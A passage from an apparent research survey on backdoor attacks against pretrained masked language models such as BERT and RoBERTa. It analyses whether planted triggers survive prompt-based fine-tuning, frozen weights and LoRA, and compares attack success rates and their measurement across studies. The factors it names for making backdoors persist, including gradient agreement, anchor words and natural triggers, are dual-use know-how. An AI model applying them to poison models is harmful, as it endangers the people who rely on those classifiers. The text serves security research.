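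Zhan and colleagues then retrained the backdoored models before release to strengthen the backdoor and make the gradients agree. Gradient agreement went from negative to slightly positive, and the backdoor's success rate after the clean updates rose to between 21% and 74%. The backdoor's initial strength also mattered. Among variants with similar gradient agreement, the weakest kept 23% success and the strongest up to 95%. They caution that they could not fully separate the effects of strength and gradient agreement, and that a calculation at the released weights cannot predict thousands of later steps.

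*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared two triggers on SST-2. After clean fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 70% for the trigger with a gradient similarity of 0.20 and stayed at 100% for the trigger with 0.60. The trigger with higher similarity survived better, as the theory predicts, but the theory also predicts that an attack with positive similarity should not weaken, and the one at 0.20 did. One possible reason is that the paper measured gradients at the last layer's token vectors instead of at the weights. Two triggers are too few to establish a similarity threshold for survival.

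The first-order formula also ignores curvature, which is how quickly the gradient itself changes as the weights move. *BadCLIP++* (2026), which attacks models that match images with text, gives an upper limit on the rise in backdoor loss after one clean step:

$$\Delta L_P \leq -\eta \, \nabla L_P \cdot \nabla L_{FT} + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\eta^2 \lVert \nabla L_{FT} \rVert^2$$

The constant $\kappa$ bounds the curvature. Since the last term grows with the square of the learning rate, a large step can damage a backdoor even when the gradients agree. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) reports a result consistent with this for a model that reasons in vectors instead of words. After 25 epochs (passes through the clean data), attack success was still at least 99% at learning rates up to 0.00003. At 0.0001, it fell to 33% without weight decay, 69% with a decay of 0.01 and 0% with 0.1, so weight decay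 had no consistent effect.

Zhan, Cui and *BadCLIP++* all train for gradient agreement in some form. BToP's and NOTABLE's losses contain no such term, so under this theory their backdoors could persist but are not guaranteed to.

### Few-shot training makes few updates

With 16 examples for each of two classes, 10 epochs of training make at most 320 updates, one per example in each epoch. Each Adam step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.00001 a weight can move by about 320 × 0.00001 = 0.0032 in total. *Adam* gives a looser limit for weights whose gradients are usually zero, about 3.2 times the learning rate per step at the default settings, which raises the total to about 0.01. Batches of eight examples would cut the number of updates to 40 and the usual limit to 0.0004.

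For comparison, BERT's weights start pretraining as random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02. Few-shot training changes each weight only slightly, but a network adds up the effects of many weights. Suppose a neuron has 1,024 inputs, each equal to 1 or -1. If every weight moves by 0.0032 in the direction that raises the neuron's output for one particular set of input values, the output rises by 1,024 × 0.0032, or about 3.3. If the moves are unrelated to the input values, the typical change is only 32 × 0.0032, or about 0.1. Fine-tuning works because it coordinates small changes across many weights. The backdoor is safe only if the changes that fit the model to clean reviews are mostly unrelated to its response to the trigger.

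A backdoored network may be unusually sensitive to small changes. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) finds that the loss of backdoored image classifiers varies less smoothly with the weights than that of clean ones. A short trigger has to change the output a lot, which requires sharp responses somewhere in the network.

Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the weights only slightly. *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (2020) compared BERT's weights before and after ordinary fine-tuning on a set of standard language tasks, which took between 100 and 10,000 updates. The weights stayed very close to their starting values, though they moved further with more updates. At the same learning rate and number of updates, Adam's limit on how far the weights can move is the same for a cloze prompt and a new classifier head. The small changes are therefore a reason to expect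 the backdoor to survive few-shot training in general, whether or not it uses prompts.

*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) reports that fine-tuning removes backdoors in a model's higher layers but not those in its first layers. BToP's loss can change any layer, so we can't tell from the form of the loss alone which of these layers will hold the backdoor.

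### When prompt-based fine-tuning is nearly linear

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) gives the most developed theory of why fine-tuning with prompts might change a model less, though it does not cover backdoors. It examines when fine-tuning shows "kernel behaviour", which means that the model's output changes almost linearly with the weights and that the gradient of the output for any given input stays about the same throughout training.

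Under these conditions, one function of two inputs, the kernel, describes how training on one changes the output on the other:

$$K(x, x') = \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x')$$

Here $f$ is the model's score, and the gradients are taken at the downloaded model's weights. With plain gradient descent, training on a clean review $x_t$ changes the score of a triggered text $x^*$ by about $-\eta \, \chi_t \, K(x^*, x_t)$. The factor $\chi_t$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the score, and it is close to zero when the model already gives the right answer confidently. The triggered text's score should therefore barely change if the model can already do the task, or if the kernel value is small, meaning that the scores of triggered and clean texts depend on the weights in different ways.

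Malladi and colleagues prove that prompt-based fine-tuning approaches kernel behaviour as the network becomes infinitely wide, provided that the prompt turns the task into a natural fill-in-the-blank problem. They assume that an infinitely wide pretrained model would solve such a task perfectly without further training. A randomly initialised head cannot meet this condition because its initial predictions are no better than chance, however good the pretrained model is.

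They tested the theory on RoBERTa-base with 14 tasks and 16 or 64 examples per class. On 12 tasks, a classifier built from the kernel alone came close to the accuracy of prompt-based fine-tuning. Eight of those, including sentiment in film and product reviews, showed kernel behaviour fairly consistently. Without a prompt, the kernel classifier fell up to 16 percentage points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap was 3 points with a prompt. The test was fairly generous to head-based fine-tuning, because they trained the new head separately first instead of starting from random numbers.

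Kernel behaviour failed consistently on five tasks, and Malladi and colleagues suggest that awkward prompts were the cause. The prompt for classifying questions was a mask and a colon. In two tasks about inference between sentences, putting "Maybe" between the sentences made the text ungrammatical. News topics were different because the kernel could solve the task, but the learning rate that gave Adam its best accuracy was too high for kernel behaviour. The theory for Adam also covers only early training. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) builds on the same account and checks for near-linear training in LLaMA-3-8B, a much larger model that generates text.

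The result has several gaps when applied to backdoors. A nearly linear change can still be large. The test for linearity was lenient, because a linearised model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning. All the measurements used clean text on clean models, so the approximation could still fail near a trigger that causes a sudden jump in the output.

*Selective Amnesia* (2022) applies kernel theory to backdoors in image classifiers. It builds on *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020) and traces forgetting to the overlap between the triggered inputs and the new training data, and to the residual, the gap between the new labels and the model's current answers. It tests the role of the residual by retraining a backdoored classifier on 1,000 clean images, with wrong labels on a growing share of them. Both accuracy and attack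 success fell to almost zero. With correct labels the residual is small, so the theory predicts little forgetting.

Other studies of image classifiers agree. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) finds that plain fine-tuning barely changes the weights and suggests the reason is that the model already fits the clean images. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024), most of the attacks tested survived fine-tuning even when it used all the available clean data. The classifiers in these studies had already been trained on the task, whereas the coding models that lost most of their backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' experiments were being trained on something new. This difference could explain the conflicting results, though the studies differ in many other ways.

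A user of a masked language model is somewhere in between. Malladi and colleagues found that, before any training, a prompted model did much better than chance on film reviews but was close to chance on most sentence-pair tasks. The residual is therefore smaller for film reviews, and forgetting should be milder. Adam weakens this argument because only the sign of $\chi_t$ matters in Malladi and colleagues' formula for early training, so a small error can produce as large a step as a big one, although steps in opposite directions may cancel.

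### Frozen weights cannot forget

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a network trains on something new and loses behaviour it learned earlier. Kurita and colleagues named it the main threat to a planted backdoor. Wei and colleagues conclude that the frozen weights in prompt-tuning make the backdoor "immune to catastrophic forgetting".

Training doesn't change the frozen weights, but the soft prompt can still change the output at [MASK]. BToP's attacker trained the trigger without a soft prompt, so adding one could in principle weaken the trigger's effect. Only a user who keeps a fixed template and trains nothing gets exactly the mask representation that the attacker left. Freezing the weights also protects a backdoor at [CLS], so this argument for survival is not specific to [MASK].

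### A new head does not erase a backdoor

Once trained, a new classifier head assigns a label to every vector it receives, including one that an attacker has tied to a trigger. If the backdoor controls the [CLS] output and survives fine-tuning, the head will map the attacker's vector to a label much as a verbalizer does at [MASK].

Kurita and colleagues found that a backdoor can survive head-based training far longer than a few-shot run. They took poisoned BERT models that classify from the [CLS] output and fine-tuned them on all of SST-2, which takes about 6,300 updates. Their learning rate started at 0.00002 and fell steadily, so Adam could move each weight by at most about 0.06, some 20 times the few-shot limit. Most of the attacks still worked on almost every input. Their attackers knew the task and had data from it or from a similar one, an advantage that BToP's attacker lacks. The method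 of poisoning also mattered. When the attacker had only IMDB reviews, ordinary poisoning succeeded on 14.5% of inputs, while a version that penalised opposing gradients succeeded on 99.8%.

Xu and colleagues give a reason to expect more damage at [CLS]. In their plots, head-based fine-tuning shifted the [CLS] vector drastically. But the plots come from testing triggers found in a clean model. Those triggers had little effect on [CLS] in the first place, so the plots don't show what happens to a planted backdoor. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) finds that ordinary fine-tuning largely preserves the relative positions of groups of vectors with the same label. Both findings can be true, because the groups can move a long way without changing their relative positions much.

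### Predictions that experiments can check

The arguments make different predictions, so experiments can test them separately.

| What might protect the backdoor | What experiments should then find |
|---|---|
| The user reads the output that the attacker fixed | A backdoor at [MASK] works better on classifiers that read [MASK], and one at [CLS] works better on those that read [CLS] |
| Training makes few, small updates | Attack success falls with more examples, more epochs or a higher learning rate, for cloze prompts and new heads alike |
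| The task is close to pretraining | Attacks survive better on film reviews than on inference between sentences, and worse when the user reverses the label words |
| The weights are frozen | Attack success stays level as the training set grows, while it falls if the user trains all the weights with a similar prompt |
| The trigger's score is far from the boundary | Triggers that start close to the boundary change label first |

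A fair test of cloze prompts would compare a backdoor at [MASK] under a prompt with an equally strong one at [CLS] under a new head, using the same examples, learning rate and number of updates. If both attacks work on nearly every input, one backdoor could be much closer to failing without the success rates showing it. Measuring how far each triggered vector moves during training, relative to the shift that would flip its label, would reveal the difference.

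## Attack success after prompt-based fine-tuning

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues and Mei and colleagues measured how often the attack still worked after the user's training, not how far a triggered mask representation moved during it. By that measure, both BToP and NOTABLE remain almost fully effective after prompt-based fine-tuning. However, the two success rates are defined differently, and the users in the two experiments had very different amounts of clean data.

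### BToP with few labelled examples

Xu and colleagues poisoned RoBERTa-large in a single pass through 30,000 Wikipedia sentences from the Wikitext dataset. They then fine-tuned the model as a user would, on six tasks for 10 epochs each. They used 16 labelled examples per class for four of the tasks, and 64 for fake-review and fake-news detection because those were harder.

The table gives averages over each task's four templates.

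| Task | Examples per class | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, poisoned model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 64 | 85.9% | 83.8% | 99.7% |
| Fake news | 64 | 76.8% | 75.2% | 99.8% |
| Hate speech | 16 | 81.8% | 79.3% | 99.6% |
| IMDB film reviews | 16 | 85.7% | 84.4% | 98.1% |
| SST-2 film-review sentences | 16 | 85.5% | 88.9% | 99.9% |
| News topics | 16 | 87.1% | 86.0% | 100% |

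Averaged over the six tasks, classifiers built from the clean model had an accuracy of 83.8%, and those built from the poisoned model had 82.9%. The poisoned model did better on SST-2, probably by chance, since accuracy varies a lot with so few examples. The spread for the clean model on fake news, for instance, was 7.1 points. Neither the experiment nor a user could therefore detect a loss of a point or two.

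In theory, few-shot training favours the attacker most because it makes so few updates to the model. Xu and colleagues also tried larger training sets, but success rates changed little even with 128 clean examples per class, eight times as many as before. The phrases used in their other attack, AToP, had not been trained into the model, and they lost much of their effect as the training set grew. The extra examples therefore changed how the model responded to odd phrases but did not remove the planted backdoor.

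### Six chances to change a label

Xu and colleagues calculate BToP's success rate on the test inputs that the classifier labels correctly without a trigger. An attack on one of these inputs counts as a success if any of the six triggers changes the label.

An attack can score higher on this measure by having more triggers. If each of the six triggers independently flipped 30% of inputs, all six would fail on $0.7^6$, or about 12%, of inputs, so the attack would score 88%. If each flipped 48%, the attack would score about 98%, roughly BToP's result on IMDB.

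If the triggers work as designed, however, they are not independent. If "cf" makes every film review positive and "mn" makes every review negative, each trigger flips only about half of the correctly labelled reviews, because the other half already have the label it produces. Every correctly labelled review is flipped by one trigger or the other, so together they would score near 100%. Six erratic triggers could come close to the same score.

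The score makes it unlikely that all six triggers reliably lead to the same label. If they did, they could not change the label of any review that already had it, and the attack would score only about 50% on a balanced set of reviews.

Reliability matters in practice because a spammer wants one trigger that gets every message through. With erratic triggers, they would have to send each message several times with different triggers and hope that one worked.

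Plots by Xu and colleagues suggest that at least one trigger was reliable, though the paper doesn't report a success rate for each trigger. After fine-tuning, the mask representations of texts with "cf" were clearly separate from those of texts without it. This is consistent with the trigger overriding the rest of the text, but the plots cover only one of the six triggers, with one template.

Adding triggers can raise attack success, as in *TARGET* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which uses whole templates as triggers, such as "It was unequivocally [MASK]." On RoBERTa-large, average success over five tasks was 86.0% with one trigger template, 96.0% with two and 99.2% with five. For one collection of spam emails, success rose from 61.1% with one template to 98.6% with five. The paper doesn't explain how it combined the results from different templates, but the increase is what one would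 expect if an attack counted as successful when any of the templates worked.

Xu and colleagues also measured a useful baseline by inserting random words into inputs to classifiers built from the clean RoBERTa-large, again counting a success if any of several triggers changed the label. With sets of three triggers, each three words long, the success rate ranged from 4.0% for news topics to 21.0% for hate speech. With five-word triggers, the highest rate was 33.0%, on SST-2. Using six triggers instead of three would raise these rates, but hardly to 98%. BToP's backdoor therefore clearly has a large effect, even if the measure exaggerates each trigger's reliability.

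For tasks with more than two classes, the measure also doesn't test whether an attacker can produce every label. BToP scored 100% on the news task, which has four labels. Triggers that could only produce "politics" and "sports" would get the same score, since at least one of those labels is wrong for any story, but an attacker couldn't use them to get a story labelled "business".

*UOR* proposes two measures that would expose these problems. Both assign each trigger the label it produces most often on held-out text. The first averages success over the triggers, so erratic triggers lower the score. The second takes the success rate of the best trigger for each label and averages over the labels, counting a label with no assigned trigger as zero. If there were four labels, and some triggers reliably produced "politics" and the rest "sports", the first measure would be 100% and the second 50%.

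It is also somewhat unclear which measure Xu and colleagues used. Their paper defines success as any change of label for both BToP and AToP. But according to the instructions for their released code, *BToP/AToP*, users should set a target label when testing BToP and use the untargeted setting only for AToP. If the published figures came from targeted tests, the 100% on news would mean that the attacker could reach at least one label of their choice, but not necessarily all four.

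### NOTABLE with thousands of labelled examples

Mei and colleagues use a stricter measure of attack success: the share of triggered inputs for which the classifier outputs the label the attacker intended. Their default attack has a single trigger, "cf", tied to positive anchor words.

The attack success test seems to include only triggered inputs whose correct label is not the target label. An unpoisoned BERT classifier gave the target label to 11.2% of triggered SST-2 sentences, close to its ordinary error rate of 9.9%. This figure would have been around 50% if the test had also included positive sentences, which already have the target label.

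The experiments used the smaller version of BERT and a compressed model based on it, DistilBERT. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and RTE and CB test inference between sentences. The clean-model columns show how often a classifier without a backdoor gives the target label.

| Task | Clean training examples | BERT, clean | BERT, poisoned | DistilBERT, clean | DistilBERT, poisoned |
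|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 5,000 | 11.2% | 100% | 18.3% | 100% |
| IMDB | 6,000 | 18.5% | 100% | 11.3% | 98.9% |
| Twitter (toxic language) | 6,000 | 9.2% | 100% | 10.2% | 98.3% |
| BoolQ | 10,000 | 9.3% | 91.3% | 11.5% | 90.8% |
| RTE | 2,490 | 47.3% | 100% | 50.4% | 100% |
| CB | Not given | 18.2% | 93.9% | 18.2% | 95.5% |

Poisoning lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 points, and on two of the twelve classifiers accuracy rose slightly.

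These results are stronger evidence of control than BToP's, because one trigger produces one chosen label on nearly every input. The measure is more lenient than BToP's in one respect, since it includes inputs that the classifier would get wrong anyway, which BToP's would leave out. This matters most on RTE, where the clean BERT classifier already gave the target label to almost half of the triggered inputs.

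Attack success was lowest on BoolQ and CB. This partly fits the prediction that a backdoor should persist better on film reviews than on tasks that are awkward to phrase as a blank. But RTE, like CB, is an inference task, and the attack worked on every triggered RTE input. The tasks also differ in training set size and in how well the anchors match the user's label words, so the results don't isolate the effect of the task.

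The users in this experiment had between 2,490 and 10,000 clean examples, about 80 to 310 times as many as the 32 in a typical two-class few-shot task. Mei and colleagues give no training set size for CB. Their list of datasets instead includes MNLI, another inference dataset, with 5,000 examples.

More examples do not necessarily mean more updates. One pass through 5,000 examples in batches of 32 takes 157 updates, while ten passes through 32 examples, one at a time, take 320. The larger set is still a harder test in one respect, because thousands of different reviews constrain the model's behaviour more than 32 do. NOTABLE's results therefore show that a backdoor can survive prompt-based fine-tuning on plenty of clean data, but not what happens with 16 examples per class. The theory suggests that a backdoor should survive more easily with so few.

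### Which parts of the poisoning NOTABLE needs

Mei and colleagues repeated the attack with parts of it removed or reduced, using hand-written prompts on three tasks. The last row of the table repeats the rates for the clean BERT model.

| Poisoning | SST-2 | IMDB | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Hand-picked anchor words only | 99.0% | 98.5% | 70.1% |
| Searched anchor words only | 100% | 67.8% | 95.5% |
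| Embedding layer frozen | 100% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Encoder frozen | 35.0% | 13.7% | 14.6% |
| 1% of texts poisoned instead of 10% | 98.6% | 83.2% | 81.1% |
| None | 11.2% | 18.5% | 9.2% |

Mei and colleagues suggest that the hand-picked anchor words did worse on Twitter because tweets contain many nonsense words. That doesn't explain why the searched words did worst on IMDB. The search used long texts, including customer reviews, so its words should have suited long film reviews. Each list may instead have happened to match the user's label words better on some tasks than on others.

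The user's label words in this test were ordinary, hand-written ones that stayed the same throughout. The test shows that the attacker's choice of anchors matters, but not what happens when a user picks words the attacker would never guess, such as "cat" and "dog". BToP doesn't depend on guessing the label words, but its published success rate allows the attacker six triggers. Neither experiment measures how well a single trigger works against label words truly unknown to the attacker.

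Changing only the embedding layer, with the encoder frozen during poisoning, was nearly useless on two of the three tasks. Attack success on IMDB was 13.7%, lower than the 18.5% for a clean model with no backdoor. On Twitter, it was only about five percentage points above the clean rate. The attack still partly worked on SST-2, where the 35.0% success rate was about three times the clean rate.

The attacker may have failed to plant a working backdoor without changing the encoder, or the user's training may have erased one that worked. Mei and colleagues favour the second explanation, but testing it would require measuring attack success both before and after the user's training. They report only the rate afterwards, so the result does not show that a backdoor in the encoder lasts longer.

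With only 2% poisoned text, the attack worked on at least 93.7% of triggered inputs in each task, and with 5% it worked on all of them. Tying triggers to negative anchors, or separate triggers to positive and negative anchors, gave success rates above 99%. This is direct evidence that an attacker can reach either label of a two-class task, which BToP's measure only suggests.

### What happened when others repeated BToP

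Two other groups tested BToP in papers presenting their own attacks, so they had no reason to favor it. Both found that it usually survived fine-tuning, but less reliably than in the original experiment.

Mei and colleagues compared BToP with NOTABLE after clean training with hand-written prompts. BToP's success rate was 98.5% on SST-2, 93.5% on Twitter and 80.1% on BoolQ, while NOTABLE's was 100%, 100% and 91.3%. The users' training sets had thousands of examples, so BToP can survive much larger sets than Xu and colleagues tried. Mei and colleagues do not explain how they applied their targeted measure to BToP's six triggers, so the exact size of the gap is hard to interpret.

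Tan and colleagues stayed closer to the original set-up, with 16 examples per class, 10 epochs and the same learning rate. They tested three models on five tasks: film reviews, Yelp and Amazon customer reviews, spam text messages and spam emails. BToP's average success rate was 97.8% on RoBERTa-large and 96.8% on BERT-large. On ALBERT-large, a BERT variant, it was 86.3%, with a low of 58.1% on spam text messages.

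The two papers share only one combination of model and dataset, RoBERTa-large on SST-2. Tan and colleagues measured 92.6% attack success on it, compared with 99.9% in the original paper. The papers used different templates, which might account for the gap. Tan and colleagues also describe BToP's training as using cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors, whereas the original loss uses the distance between them. If they trained it that way, they tested a variant of BToP.

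Poisoning also reduced accuracy more in their tests. On BERT-large, average accuracy fell from 87.9% with a clean model to 83.6% with BToP, and on spam emails it fell from 84.7% to 75.7%. A user who compared several downloaded models might reject this one for its lower accuracy without suspecting a backdoor.

The more serious disagreement is about the effect of clean data. Tan and colleagues varied the training set from 8 to 256 examples per class and found that more examples weakened their own attack. They state that BToP and ProAttack weakened similarly. Xu and colleagues, however, found little change in BToP up to 128 examples per class.

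Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of six triggers works, which could hide a decline. Suppose the triggers are independent and each flips 80% of inputs after few-shot training but only 50% after training on more examples. The share of inputs on which all six fail rises from $0.2^6$ to $0.5^6$, so the success rate by this measure falls only from 99.99% to 98.4%. Testing a single trigger would show a fall of 30 percentage points. This would reconcile the two findings if Tan and colleagues scored BToP's triggers one at a time, but they do not say whether they did. The groups also used different tasks and templates, and Tan and colleagues trained on up to twice as many examples.

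Reporting each trigger's success rate at every training set size would show whether more clean data affects BToP. Until someone does, the claim that it has no effect is less well supported than the claim that BToP survives few-shot training.

### Newer models, ordinary words and longer training

All the models in these experiments date from 2018 or 2019. RoBERTa-large is the main large model in the BToP work, and NOTABLE's six-task results come from two smaller models. No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat either main experiment on a newer or larger masked model.

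The closest recent test covers attacks related to BToP. In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) poisoned BERT with NeuBA, the attack that Xu and colleagues adapted, and with two versions of an attack by Shen and colleagues. They then fine-tuned it on nine tasks without cloze prompts. NeuBA's success rate averaged about 45%, against 11% for a clean model, while both versions of Shen and colleagues' attack averaged at least 90%. On IMDB, NeuBA's success rate was 11.2%, barely above the clean model's 9.3%.

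These results show that tying a trigger to a vector does not guarantee that the backdoor survives fine-tuning, and that attacks with very similar designs can perform very differently. BToP's high success rates therefore cannot be assumed to hold for every attack of its kind. The results do not show how BToP itself would perform with a cloze prompt.

ShadowMask, the attack in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, uses the real English words "scooted" and "smirked" as triggers. But the attack counts as successful when the model generates the attacker's text, such as a command that deletes a user's files, so it does not replicate BToP or NOTABLE.

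The main tests in BToP and NOTABLE use only rare fragments such as "cf" as triggers, and the published success rates do not cover ordinary words that also appear in the user's training data. An ordinary word would be harder to notice, but it would be less likely to keep working as a trigger after fine-tuning. If the attacker chose "film", the user's clean reviews would contain the trigger with correct labels, and training on them would work against the backdoor.

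Tan and colleagues use templates as triggers, which are more natural and worked on 99.6% of inputs on RoBERTa-large after few-shot training. But the attacker has to know more. Tan and colleagues poisoned one model with labelled film reviews and another with labelled emails, then tested each on similar tasks. The attacker also has to control the template around the text, although a user's spam filter would normally add that template itself.

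The aim was for the model to respond to a strong tone in general, not just to particular wordings. With five new templates in a similar tone, average attack success was 98.4% on BERT-large, 81.7% on ALBERT-large and 50.2% on RoBERTa-large. Training on more variations of each template raised RoBERTa-large's average to 93.2%. An attacker can plant a trigger that reads naturally, at least when they know the task, but whether it works with new wordings depends heavily on the model and the poisoning.

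It is also unclear whether the backdoor survives long training on clean data. The few-shot runs make a few hundred updates, or at most a few thousand with 128 examples per class. NOTABLE's users had more data, but Mei and colleagues report success only at the end of training, so their results do not show whether the backdoor was weakening. In the coding models that Zhan and colleagues studied, 3,000 clean updates removed most of the backdoor. Those models and tasks were very different, but a user who keeps retraining a spam filter on new messages could also make thousands of updates. Neither BToP's nor NOTABLE's main experiment tests this kind of repeated retraining.

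## Comparisons between ways of adapting the model

High attack success rates after prompt-based fine-tuning show that prompted classifiers are vulnerable, but not that they are more vulnerable than other classifiers. Most published comparisons change both how much of the model the user trains and which output the classifier uses at once. Together, these comparisons give fairly strong evidence that freezing the model preserves a backdoor, but much weaker evidence that taking the label from the [MASK] output does.

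### BToP with a frozen model

Wei and colleagues tested BToP on classifiers trained with P-tuning, which freezes the poisoned model and trains only a soft prompt. They used two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa on six tasks. The training sets had between 2,490 and 9,427 examples, so this was not a few-shot test. In the table, Yelp-5 is the task of predicting a review's star rating. The last column gives the range over the four models.

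| Task | Accuracy, clean RoBERTa-large | Accuracy, poisoned RoBERTa-large | Attack success, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 70.51% | 68.35% | 100% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 69.53% | 64.55% | 99.87–99.95% |
| AG News (four topics) | 90.27% | 88.65% | 99.70–100% |
| Yelp-5 | 60.84% | 49.88% | 99.34–99.59% |
| Enron spam (emails) | 96.18% | 95.76% | 76.33–91.81% |
| SMS spam (text messages) | 99.10% | 99.28% | 99.85–100% |

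The attack worked at least 99% of the time in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and task. All four exceptions were on Enron spam, and Wei and colleagues don't explain them. The prompt is unlikely to be the reason, because the SMS task used the same question and the same label words, "yes" and "no". Emails are longer than text messages, which may weaken the trigger's effect. Yelp reviews can be long too, but with five possible ratings, a weaker effect may be enough to change the label.

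An attack counted as a success here if any of six triggers led to a wrong label, so the table doesn't show how reliable each trigger was. A separate experiment by Wei and colleagues gives partial evidence. They modified BToP to make it harder to detect, by adding a loss term that spreads the triggered outputs apart. They had the classifier label each trigger on its own, then measured how often the trigger produced the same label inside a news story. With the weakest version of the added term, triggers on RoBERTa-base produced the same label about 100% of the time. So, at least on news topics, BToP's success with a frozen model doesn't seem to depend on having six tries with unreliable triggers.

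These classifiers probably read the output at [MASK]. Wei and colleagues write that they trained them with P-tuning v2, which they otherwise attack through [CLS]. But the classifiers' accuracy of 88% is closer to the paper's P-tuning result for the same model and task (88.8%) than to its P-tuning v2 results (about 92% to 93%).

### The accuracy cost

The 11-point loss on Yelp-5 could expose the attack. The poisoned RoBERTa-large scored 49.88%, barely better than the 47.16% of a clean BERT-base, a much smaller model. Half of the 24 BToP classifiers lost more than one percentage point. The losses from poisoning were smaller under P-tuning v2, and Wei and colleagues suggest that its larger number of trainable vectors makes the classifier rely less on the pretrained model.

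By the same reasoning, training all the weights can repair some of the damage that poisoning does to the model's ordinary abilities, but training only a short soft prompt mostly can't. Freezing the model would then preserve both the backdoor and the damage that could reveal it. To notice the damage, the user would have to try another model on the same task, since a score of 49.88% could also mean that star ratings are hard to predict.

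### Freezing the model compared with training all of it

Wei and colleagues conclude that prompt-tuning is more vulnerable than fine-tuning, but they compared the two directly for only one attack, one model and one task. They poisoned RoBERTa-base and adapted it to AG News with training sets of different sizes. Attack success fell gradually as the training set grew when they trained all the weights, but stayed high when they froze the model and trained a prompt.

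This test used POR instead of BToP. POR is the paper's name for the attack by Shen and colleagues, which fixes the output at [CLS]. The test therefore supports the argument that frozen weights retain a backdoor, but it doesn't show whether a classifier that reads [MASK] is more vulnerable than one that reads [CLS].

Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, compared more training methods. Besides soft prompts, they tested LoRA, which learns a small correction to the pretrained model's weights. Both are forms of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which freezes the pretrained model and trains a small number of added weights. The attacker knew the task was sentiment classification and used IMDB reviews to tie a trigger to one label. The trigger was the fragment "mn", the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" or a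 particular sentence structure. The user then adapted the model to SST-2 with clean data.

| Method | RoBERTa-large, "mn" | RoBERTa-large, sentence | RoBERTa-large, structure | BERT-large, "mn" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 13.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% | 77.6% |
| LoRA | 99.7% | 87.1% | 71.1% | 99.7% |
| Prompt-tuning | 100% | 97.8% | 80.6% | 98.8% |
| P-tuning | 100% | 98.6% | 72.7% | 99.3% |
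| P-tuning v2 | 43.8% | 66.3% | 66.4% | 98.3% |

Every attack worked on more than 95% of inputs before the user's training, so the low rates come from that training, not from a failure to plant the backdoor. Training all the weights gave the lowest success rate in every column, but the choice of model also mattered a great deal. Full training removed most of the "mn" backdoor from RoBERTa-large but left most of it in BERT-large.

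Results on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, look like an exception. After full training of RoBERTa-large, the "mn" trigger still worked on 99.9% of inputs and the sentence trigger on 98.3%. But these figures may not measure the backdoor. The target was label 0, which means "unacceptable" in the standard version of CoLA. Inserting "mn" into a sentence makes it ungrammatical, so a clean classifier might well choose label 0 too. The structure trigger, which needn't break the grammar, worked on only 30.2%. A clean model's rate on the same inputs would show whether the backdoor was responsible, but Zhao and colleagues don't report one.

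Because the attacks in this study target a known label rather than a fixed mask output, the study shows how the number of weights the user trains affects an attack, but it isn't evidence about cloze prompts. Even the comparison between numbers of trained weights may be inexact. Zhao and colleagues found that the learning rate was the only setting that noticeably affected attack success, and methods that train very different numbers of weights usually need different learning rates.

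### Frozen models without cloze prompts

If freezing the model is what protects a backdoor, the backdoor should survive without a cloze prompt. Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Obliviate* with several task-agnostic attacks on classifiers that read [CLS]. They froze the poisoned models' weights and adapted the models with LoRA, prefix-tuning or adapters. Prefix-tuning adds trainable vectors at every layer, much like P-tuning v2, and adapters are small trainable layers placed between the frozen ones.

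On RoBERTa-base, POR succeeded on 100% of inputs with all three methods on film reviews, news topics and hate speech. As in Wei and colleagues' tests, an attack on an input counted as successful if any of six triggers worked. Allowing six attempts raised NeuBA's score with adapters to between 98.3% and 100%, whereas its individual triggers, each aimed at a specific label, averaged only about 84%.

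These rates are much higher than NeuBA's average of about 45% in the *Patronus* experiments, where the users trained all of BERT. The two studies used different models and measures, so freezing may explain only part of the difference.

*Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024) similarly notes that BadEncoder, an attack on image models, has a high success rate when the user doesn't fine-tune the pretrained model. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), however, presents an attack that the user's fine-tuning activates. With LoRA, which trained 2.54% of the parameters, it worked on 55.0% of inputs in a test on images of digits, so training few weights doesn't guarantee a success rate near 100%.

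### Why P-tuning v2 gave mixed results

Wei and colleagues also found that freezing the pretrained model isn't always enough for a backdoor to succeed. With P-tuning v2, NeuBA and POR reached 99% success in only 19 of 48 combinations of attack, model and task, or 40%. BToP did so in 83% of combinations with P-tuning. The pretrained model was frozen in both cases, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of [MASK], because the attacks also differed and P-tuning v2 trains many more vectors than P-tuning.

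Some attacks failed almost completely. On BERT-large, NeuBA succeeded on 11.1% of RTE inputs and POR on 18.8% of Yelp-5 reviews. The backdoors in these cases may have been weak from the start. Wei and colleagues could not get NeuBA's poisoning to converge on three other models.

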